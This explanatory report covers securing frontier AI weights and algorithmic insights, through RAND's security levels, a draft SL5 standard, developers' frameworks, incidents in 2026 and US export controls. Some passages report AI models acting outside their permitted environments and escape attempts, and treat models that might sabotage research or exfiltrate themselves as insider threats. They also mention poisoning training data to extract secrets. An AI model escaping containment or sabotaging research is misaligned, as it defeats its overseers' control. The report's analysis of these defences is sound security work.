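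A popular public service may not meet that condition. If 100 million people a day each receive 2,500 tokens, the service sends out one terabyte of text a day, as much data as the model itself. The developer can limit each group of machines separately, but this protects less if an attacker reaches several groups. Research from early 2026 on compressing weights also narrows the margin these limits provide. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limits, which some called extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work and others called ineffective and very disruptive. The first description could be accurate for a research model with a few hundred users, and the second for a public chatbot.

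Encryption protects weights that a developer stores or sends, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model at a practical speed. An intruder who controls the computer around the chip could then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In the form that SL5 would need, it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the AI chip, which lets the chip prove its identity.
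2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with that key.
3. A separate system checks the signature. It releases the key to the weights only if the chip is genuine and has loaded approved software.
4. The chip blocks the surrounding computer from its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation and encrypts the result before releasing it.

The people who run the data centre can then operate the model without being able to read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use. In 2026 Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several approved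 operations to get data out.

An air gap, meaning no connection to any outside network, removes the easiest route for an attacker in another country. The attacker then needs a person on site, a smuggled device or a compromised supplier. RAND's experts still gave a state's routine operations (OC4) a 20 to 40 percent chance of getting digital access to an isolated network, and its best operations (OC5) a 60 to 80 percent chance. Developers can also shield the building and equipment to keep radio emissions in. They cannot use an air gap for a model that customers reach over the internet.

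All these technical defences depend on hardware doing what its maker promised. A chip altered at the factory could report that it was running approved software when it was not. Developers can inspect equipment, test samples before accepting a delivery and buy from several suppliers, so that an attacker has to compromise more than one. Using several suppliers is practical for network equipment but harder for advanced AI chips, because few companies make them.

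Vetting staff makes it harder for a state to place an agent in the company. Background checks and interviews can expose a false identity or a hidden connection to a foreign government. They are less useful against an honest employee whom a foreign service later bribes or blackmails, so employers have to repeat the checks and monitor sensitive work. A private company cannot search intelligence files the way a government can, and privacy laws in US states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can watch its employees.

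### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues try to turn SL5 into concrete requirements in a preliminary draft, version 0.1, written for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, with about 100 members on its technical side. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

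Its main use case is a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a developer could get much of a model's value from using it internally, and would have less need to connect it to the internet. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. Other contributors work for companies that sell AI security, including Irregular, and would benefit if developers adopted strict requirements.

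The main requirements are:

- a network for training and running the models that has no outside connection, with two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites;
- "weight enclaves" inside that network, each within a single facility, where only tested and digitally signed code may run and hardware limits the outgoing data;
- shielded rooms like those American intelligence agencies use for secret material, generally without windows and with no wireless devices, cameras or microphones;
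- enclosures around the machines in the enclaves that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, or ten billion times in power;
- five levels of staff clearance, with at least two authorised people always present in the secure rooms and an escort for anyone below the top level;
- AI chips with the protections described above, which developers have to request while the manufacturers are still designing them;
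- screening of all data from outside, because text, images or code could contain hidden attacks on the models.

The draft leaves out many ordinary security measures that SL5 would also need. It treats AI systems that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network as insider threats, but postpones measures designed specifically for them. It sets no figure for the limit on outgoing data and does not explain how to offer a protected model to the public. The company's own security chief would certify the buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. They also don't know whether private vetting can be good enough, whether suitable chips will arrive in time or whether anyone can reliably detect hidden attacks in data.

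The draft also doesn't estimate how much research speed a developer would lose, but some of the delays are clear. Researchers often write a few lines of code, run them on a model, look at the result and try again. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so every change has to be tested and signed before it runs. If approval takes half a day, a researcher who normally tries ten changes a day, each depending on the previous result, could try only two. The draft softens this by letting researchers and AI systems run experimental code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Work that needs the weights themselves, such as training, fine-tuning and studying how a model works inside, would therefore slow the most.

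These restrictions would hamper training one model across several sites even more. Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, and transfers above the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted disks. A training run that updates the weights every ten seconds makes 8,640 updates a day, but sites that exchange disks by courier once a day can combine their work only once in that time. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges as a speculative possibility for one kind of training, but accept that training across several sites may be infeasible. A developer that cannot put enough chips in one place might have to train a smaller model.

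### Why know-how is harder to guard

Most of these measures protect a large file, but an algorithmic insight can be tiny. A 2,000-character description of a training method is one 500-millionth the size of a one-terabyte model. A connection that would take three months to send the model would send the description in about a sixtieth of a second. An employee could also memorize it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights with the help of 20 experts. Its example of a small but very valuable insight is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Workshop participants said that an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Software can let researchers use weights without copying them, but there is no good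 equivalent for ideas, because researchers usually have to understand an idea to build on it.

The report lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new:

- former employees;
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation;
- surveillance from outside the building;
- surveillance from inside the building;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- planting material in training data so that a model later gives away what it knows.

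The experts worried most about spying through people, including employees who reveal something by accident. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. This makes insights vulnerable to attackers who would have little chance of stealing a well-protected model's weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means dividing the know-how so that few people, or none, know all of it. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the measures for weights:

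- ISL1 adds little beyond private test versions of AI models and better detection of intruders.
- ISL2 adds sharing on a need-to-know basis and formal exit procedures for people who leave.
- ISL3 adds formal compartments with their own access lists, a ban on personal devices for research and closer monitoring of employees' behaviour.
- ISL4 adds separate encryption for each compartment, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships and compulsory holidays, during which colleagues may notice irregularities.
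- ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights and bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments. It also includes living quarters on site.

ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, but the highest levels would change what it is like to be a researcher. They would also make it harder to combine ideas. If a developer splits twenty ideas into two compartments of ten, and each researcher can see only one compartment, nobody can see both ideas in 100 of the 190 possible pairs. The experts largely agreed that strong measures had serious drawbacks and that top-level attackers called for them, but they disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Those from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the need for soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential.

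A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. It could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. It may also spend less on guarding an insight that others are likely to discover soon for themselves.

### Can a system in daily use hold out for years?

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought standard products and practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

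Pessimists can point to many past failures. American intelligence agencies vet their staff and secure their buildings, but they have still lost secrets, including their own hacking tools. The Iranian nuclear programme and Google have also suffered serious breaches despite spending heavily on security. The risk also adds up over time, since a defence with a 10 percent chance of failing each year has a 41 percent chance of failing at least once in five years. A state with expertise years ahead of public knowledge may use a method that the defenders didn't plan for.

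Optimists can reasonably reply that most such breaches are weak evidence about terabyte-sized files. A hacking tool like EternalBlue is small enough to be smuggled out through almost any security gap, while a physical limit on outgoing data slows the theft of weights even when the attacker's method is new. Past breaches may therefore be a better guide to the safety of insights than of weights. The most capable states also run only a few OC5 operations, and a model loses value as better ones appear, so its developer may need to protect it only for a limited time. But a state with undetected access to the developer's systems can wait for the next model, so this loss of value helps the developer less than it seems to.

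Someone could also carry the weights out of the building despite their size, because a terabyte fits on a memory card. Limiting network traffic is useful only if guards, searches and a rule that two people must be present also prevent this. SL5's success therefore depends heavily on people, the area where Thiergart and colleagues are least sure that a private company can do enough.

The answer also depends on what "daily use" means. A model that a few hundred vetted people use on an isolated network could plausibly resist a top-priority operation for some time, though the chips and vetting this requires may not yet be good enough. For a model that serves millions of customers over the internet, the pessimists currently have the stronger case. RAND called for more research on how to protect such models at SL5, and the 2026 draft deals with the problem mainly by keeping protected models off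 the internet. Tests cannot fully settle the dispute. If hired attackers get the weights out, the system is weak, but if they fail, 1,000 specialists with secret methods and several years might still succeed.

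## How well do developers guard their models today?

Frontier developers promise more protection against criminals and competitors than against states. Anthropic has published the most detail, but its main security standard left out attacks by governments that specifically target the company. In 2026 it also withdrew an unconditional promise to hold back dangerous models until its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI lists its security measures but doesn't say which attackers they are meant to stop. Both companies tightened their security in 2026, but outsiders have few ways to check how well it works.

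### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy originally consisted of what Anthropic calls if-then commitments: if a model developed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safety and security measures.

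From May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard to its best models. The standard was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the policy specified which attackers this covered.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminals and terrorist groups | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
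| States using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| Insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| States that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources | No |

Going by this text alone, ASL-3 falls somewhere between RAND's SL2 and SL3. It covers organised crime but falls short of SL3, which also covers insiders, because it leaves out the insiders best placed to take the weights.

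Anthropic widened the exclusion of insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make weapons, and that they were more likely to trick the public version than to steal the weights. This argument is reasonable when applied to terrorists, but it is much weaker for a rival state, which may want the model for its own research or hacking and needs to recruit only one employee.

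The wording also led to a dispute about cloud companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models and also compete with it. He argued that their executives could probably reach the machines, so a promise to resist corporate espionage had to cover them. Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, answered that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud it used. Another employee said this threat was out of scope because he counted people with access at a partner company as insiders. Habryka estimated that this definition excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. The employee disputed that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the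 risk within a year.

The employee concluded that such a detailed policy was probably a bad idea, and version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is much less detailed. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, carry out ambitious security research and keep central records of all critical development work.

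Anthropic would still delay a model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon match the model. It would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor about to match the model had good safeguards, and its own were not yet as good. It says it might pause in other cases too. But a company in a close race with secretive rivals, some of them in China, will rarely have either kind of evidence.

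Anthropic does most of the checking itself. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether each risk report, due every three to six months, is adequate. Anthropic must show a report to an outside reviewer only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether they worked. Since July, the company has only had to show the full reports to at least 200 employees. Before that, all regular staff could read them. The change reduces the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer people could notice a problem.

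### OpenAI and other developers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for the largest models (OpenAI, 2026). According to the framework, the company protects unreleased weights by encrypting them in storage and in transit, requiring more than one person to approve access, logging that access and restricting outgoing traffic by default. It also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity.

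These measures are sensible, and several appear in RAND's SL3. But OpenAI doesn't say whether they are meant to stop a criminal gang, a bribed engineer or a foreign intelligence service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had called for the company to name the attackers it planned to withstand and to share its record of security incidents. Naming them would reveal little, since an intelligence service gains almost nothing from reading that a company is not prepared for it. The European code calls for companies to define which attackers their security should stop, so the fuller version that OpenAI must give the regulator may well name them.

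Outside auditors examine OpenAI's security using general standards such as ISO 27001. A certificate shows that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but it doesn't show that the company could resist a state. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers dangerous capabilities. Under it, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 because it thought its coming model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

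Other developers' policies from 2025 differ just as much. Google DeepMind tied its recommendations to RAND's scale, from SL2 for models that could help make weapons of mass destruction to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. xAI claimed enough security to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models, but its claim did not cover states. Meta named no class of attacker, but said it would restrict a model with critical risks to a small number of experts and protect it as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

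Chinese developers have published much less. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but no Chinese company was among the twelve that had done so by late 2025. Chinese developers that publish their weights still have unreleased models, training code and data to protect.

### An independent assessment of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. The researchers, working at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded the relevant quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

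Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
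| Treating risks, including preventing theft of weights | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The third row covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe as well as protection against theft, so a score of 21 percent there doesn't measure weight security alone. The scores are also low partly because they compare AI companies with nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop their practices. The last column is more informative because it requires only what at least one AI company has already promised.

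The assessment measures what companies wrote down, so a company could have excellent security despite a vague framework, or might not follow a detailed one. The scores do show how hard it would be to hold a company to its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation, and several companies judged their risks relative to competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry. The assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which allows more comparison with competitors but also requires regular public risk reports.

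### What developers disclosed in 2026

The best public evidence about developers' actual security comes from Anthropic's accounts of what it had to fix. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that by early April its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its model Mythos had become a worthwhile target for well-resourced attackers, and the company's staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that its access controls were not designed for. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

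During this push Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. These steps address the main routes to the weights that RAND described. They also suggest that some clusters at one of the world's leading developers could previously send data out unless someone had blocked it. According to the list of intended ASL-3 controls that Anthropic (2026) still publishes, the company planned in October 2024 to remove permanent high-level access to weights. In spring 2026 it was still cutting permanent access to the systems that hold them.

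Anthropic still has a lot of security work to do. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of important security improvements by 1 July 2027. The company also thinks it plausible that its AI could automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. The model that most needs protecting could therefore exist some months before the company finishes the improvements.

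Anthropic also tested how its researchers would work under extreme security, including on isolated networks. It planned to finish an inventory of the necessary components by May 2026, then postponed this to September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. At the time it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much productivity would fall and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had done little on the corresponding physical security. It hasn't published the productivity figures, which would help settle the dispute among RAND's experts about how burdensome strong security is.

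Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists projects that the company considered but did not select, including continuous vetting of people in high-risk jobs, confidential computing throughout research and extra protection for its most valuable algorithmic insights. The company may be working on these elsewhere. But it made neither vetting nor the protection of insights one of its two flagship projects, although a capable state has its best chance with people and insights.

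Suppliers remain a weak point. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of it in April 2026, and the contractors took no weights or customer data. The quick response is encouraging, but Anthropic discovered the access only because of an outside tip.

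Several developers' AI models also acted outside their permitted environments in 2026, so developers now have to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. Anthropic admitted that in its testing environments it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, which was configuring the environment correctly. The worst incidents happened in an outside tester's environment, so they show little about how Anthropic stores weights. Anthropic has since added software that detects and stops escape attempts as they happen.

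In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded to its own incidents by promising stronger monitoring and containment throughout training. It says it now monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and interrupts high-risk activity. A system that watches for a model sending out its own weights could also catch a human thief using the same route.

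Few outsiders have estimated the security level that developers have reached, and their estimates rest on little inside knowledge. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, put its fictional leading American company at SL2 in early 2026, with SL3 in progress and protection against states "barely on the horizon". Anthropic's disclosures are broadly consistent with that guess. Its improvements since April may have moved it closer to SL3, but nothing it has published suggests that it has reached SL4.

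### Why a company may spend too little

A developer pays the full price of strong security but bears only part of the loss if its weights are stolen. After a theft, it still has its model and its customers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it might not lose any sales if a Chinese intelligence service ran a stolen copy for its own purposes, but the United States would lose part of its military or economic advantage.

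Suppose better security costs a developer $1 billion a year in staff, equipment and slower research, and reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 20 to 10 percent. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion and the country another $20 billion, the company saves an average of only $200 million a year and has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion. Including the country's loss raises the average saving to $2.2 billion, which makes the spending worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but the company's saving will be well below the total whenever much of the harm falls on others. The gap widens if the company expects a theft to go unnoticed or stay secret.

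Securing models slows their development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that containing advanced models may now take substantial computing power and slow training, and OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it improved its safeguards. Strong security also reduces openness, and researchers who can't discuss each other's work may prefer another employer.

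Competition makes this worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company's main justification for its new policy is a collective action problem. If Anthropic slowed down for safety and others didn't, it would fall behind and the least careful companies would set the pace. Theft adds to the difficulty because a thief can choose the easiest target. Suppose four companies have equally good models and each faces a 10 percent chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one loses its weights is 34 percent. If one company made it impossible to steal its weights, that chance would fall only to 27 percent.

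This argument deserves close scrutiny because it suits a company that wants to be free of an expensive promise. It is more convincing about pausing than about security. A company that protects its weights keeps its lead over a would-be thief whatever its rivals do, and it may work out methods that others can adopt cheaply. Companies also have private reasons to invest in security, including protecting the unreleased models they use for research and meeting customers' expectations that their data will be safe. Anthropic probably would not have reassigned 150 engineers without such reasons. These reasons seem strong enough for companies to pay for protection against criminals, but SL4 and SL5 cost much more and mainly protect against states.

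### Government help and government rules

Governments can provide help that companies cannot buy, such as checks against classified records and experience in guarding classified facilities, and RAND thought SL5 would probably require it. A rule covering every frontier developer would also remove the fear of falling behind domestic competitors, and it would raise security at the weakest company, which a voluntary effort by the most careful company cannot do.

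Existing law does little of this. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only "appropriate" security is hard to catch in a breach, so the law may encourage vague commitments. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, and a quiet theft by an intelligence service might never cause either. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. Combined with a duty to report, this would remove much of the uncertainty about whether such thefts have happened.

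One argument against mandates is that a legal list of controls could be out of date within a year or two. Anthropic abandoned its own lists partly because they were too rigid. A regulator could instead name the attackers a developer must withstand and have independent experts judge the evidence, which is close to what Anthropic recommends. But there are few such experts, and much of the evidence would have to stay secret. Small developers could struggle with the costs, and a broad rule about guarding weights would conflict with publishing them. Strict rules in one country would also slow its companies relative to foreign ones. If the rules delayed a developer by six months and its lead over China was seven months, the model might be hardly worth stealing by the time it was ready.

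Paying for security with public money would avoid some of these problems, but it would subsidise companies that already spend billions on computing. It would also bring the government closer to the models, since an agency that vets a developer's staff and inspects its networks would know how to get at the weights.

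## Can export controls keep AI software and know-how at home?

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. They restrict people willing to obey them, so they do little to stop a thief. The United States had a control on the weights of the most powerful closed models from January 2025 to November 2026, but never enforced it and has not replaced it. It mainly restricts compute instead, including, since 19 November 2026, computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Two Chinese developers reportedly face delays, but the one delay that had already happened came too early for the new rule to have caused it.

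### How the law treats knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An item that isn't on the list usually needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is intended for a forbidden use such as weapons development.

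A company can export knowledge without shipping anything. An engineer who emails the design of a controlled laser to Shanghai, or describes it over the phone, has exported it to China. Showing the design to a Chinese citizen in California is a "deemed export", which generally needs the same licence. Employers therefore have to consider nationality when they decide who may work on controlled technology. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the form of a program that people write and read), but not the compiled version that a machine runs. It also exempts permanent residents, so it would not have applied to Linwei Ding, the Google engineer.

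Export regulations mostly don't cover published information. If someone makes unclassified technology or software available to the public, with no limits on passing it on, anyone may send it anywhere. This includes conference papers and files on public websites. Research that scientists intend to publish has a similar exemption, provided they haven't agreed to keep the results secret.

Export controls do not cover most AI know-how. The control list includes technology for making advanced chips, but generally not knowledge of which data mixture works best or why a training run failed. An employee who takes such knowledge may face penalties under trade-secret law, but the company usually needs no licence to share it with a foreign partner.

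### The dispute over encryption software

In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the spread of software by treating strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could generally export only weak versions, often with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys. A computer that tested a million keys per second would try them all in 13 days, and 100 such computers would need three hours.

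Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper and source code for Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. The State Department told him he would need an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and in May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States*. The panel held that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so the constitutional protection of free speech applied. The export rules imposed a "prior restraint" because Bernstein needed official permission before he could publish. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

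The ruling has less legal force than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they did, the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the constitution protects source code as speech, but this protection does not rule out all regulation.

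The Bernstein argument is strongest for algorithmic insights. Requiring a licence to publish a paper on a new training method would restrain the exchange of ideas between researchers, which was the panel's main concern. The argument is weaker for weights, because hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers and the panel limited its ruling to source code. A government that restricted the private transfer of closed weights would probably have a stronger case than one that banned publishing them.

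The controls also failed in practice because programmers in other countries could write strong encryption themselves, and once a program was published, people anywhere could copy it. Open-weight models spread in the same way. But a graduate student could write Snuffle alone, while training a frontier model takes hardware that a government can control.

### The control on model weights

BIS made its only attempt to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted chip exports worldwide and added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication).

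An H100 chip can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, though developers typically get well under half of that in training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one chip would need about 7,900 years to reach the threshold, and 100,000 chips would need 29 days. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which at this speed would be about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold.

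Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing power was used to train them. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because withholding them would achieve little when anyone could download something better. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. Developers needed a licence to send the weights of covered models to any country, with exceptions mainly for companies from the United States and close allies.

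A developer that keeps its weights secret does not want to give them to a Chinese competitor, so the control would mostly have affected where American companies could store their own models and which foreign partners could host them. It might also have helped prosecutors if an insider took weights. Wilfully breaking the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the government does not have to prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign state, which it failed to prove against Ding.

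The threshold was also a poor measure of what a model can do. Distillation can give a model some of a rival's capabilities with far less computing power and without the rival's weights, so the control would not have stopped it.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, and two days earlier BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. Chip companies had lobbied against it. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would have lost sales, called the rule "poorly calibrated" in comments to BIS and objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of how customers used them (SIA, 2025). This complaint concerned chips more than weights, but the control on weights was in the same rule and was withdrawn with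 it.

The control stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect even though BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. BIS formally removed it on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected companies, confirms that ECCN 4E091 and a related rule on foreign-made weights are gone.

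| Asset | US export controls in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | Licence needed for about 45 countries, and for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere |
| Computing power rented outside the United States | Licence needed to supply large amounts to Chinese-headquartered companies |
| Closed weights | No entry on the list; a licence may still be necessary for embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and forbidden uses |
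| Unpublished know-how about training models | Generally the same as closed weights |
| Open weights and published research | Mostly outside the regulations |

### Chips, and then rented chips

A government that cannot easily stop files and ideas from crossing a border can try to deny its rival the hardware needed to use them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

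Chinese companies that could not buy the best AI chips got around the export controls by renting time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. Since October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said clearly that this covered renting, so Chinese companies seemed free to use the chips over the internet.

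The United States has also loosened its policy on selling chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for some applications to sell to China with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, the eligible chips include Nvidia's H200. The rule, as released by the Federal Register, limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive, and requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. The H200 has the same score as the H100 on BIS's measure of computing power. The United States may therefore license the sale of a chip to a company in Shanghai while restricting the same company's use of an equally powerful one in Malaysia.

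### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting remote access to the chips. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

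The new control applies to data centres outside the United States that provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or about 20 other places under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is there. It requires a licence from:

- a supplier that sends advanced chips or servers to a data centre, if it knows that the centre provides or will provide this much power to such companies;
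- an operator that already has the chips and starts using them in this way, even if someone else imported them;
- an operator that was already providing such a service before the rule and wants to continue.

BIS gave existing operators 90 days. VOA reports that, in guidance of 1 December, BIS said some of them must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to keep operating, and that it would review requests case by case. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't name the legal prohibition these licences would lift. It contains only a warning that operators without a licence could "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

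The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. To get a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without reaching the threshold. The limit is 222 for Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Sites that work together as a single system count as one site.

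A developer running 757 H100s continuously would need about 37 years to reach the chip-hours that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4. But DeepSeek reported only 2.788 million chip-hours for the final training of V3, on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The 757 chips could reach that total in about five months. The threshold would therefore stop a company from training a frontier model on rented machines, but not from training one like V3, which was among the best open-weight models when DeepSeek published it in December 2024. A company could also rent smaller groups of chips from several unconnected data centres and run separate experiments on each.

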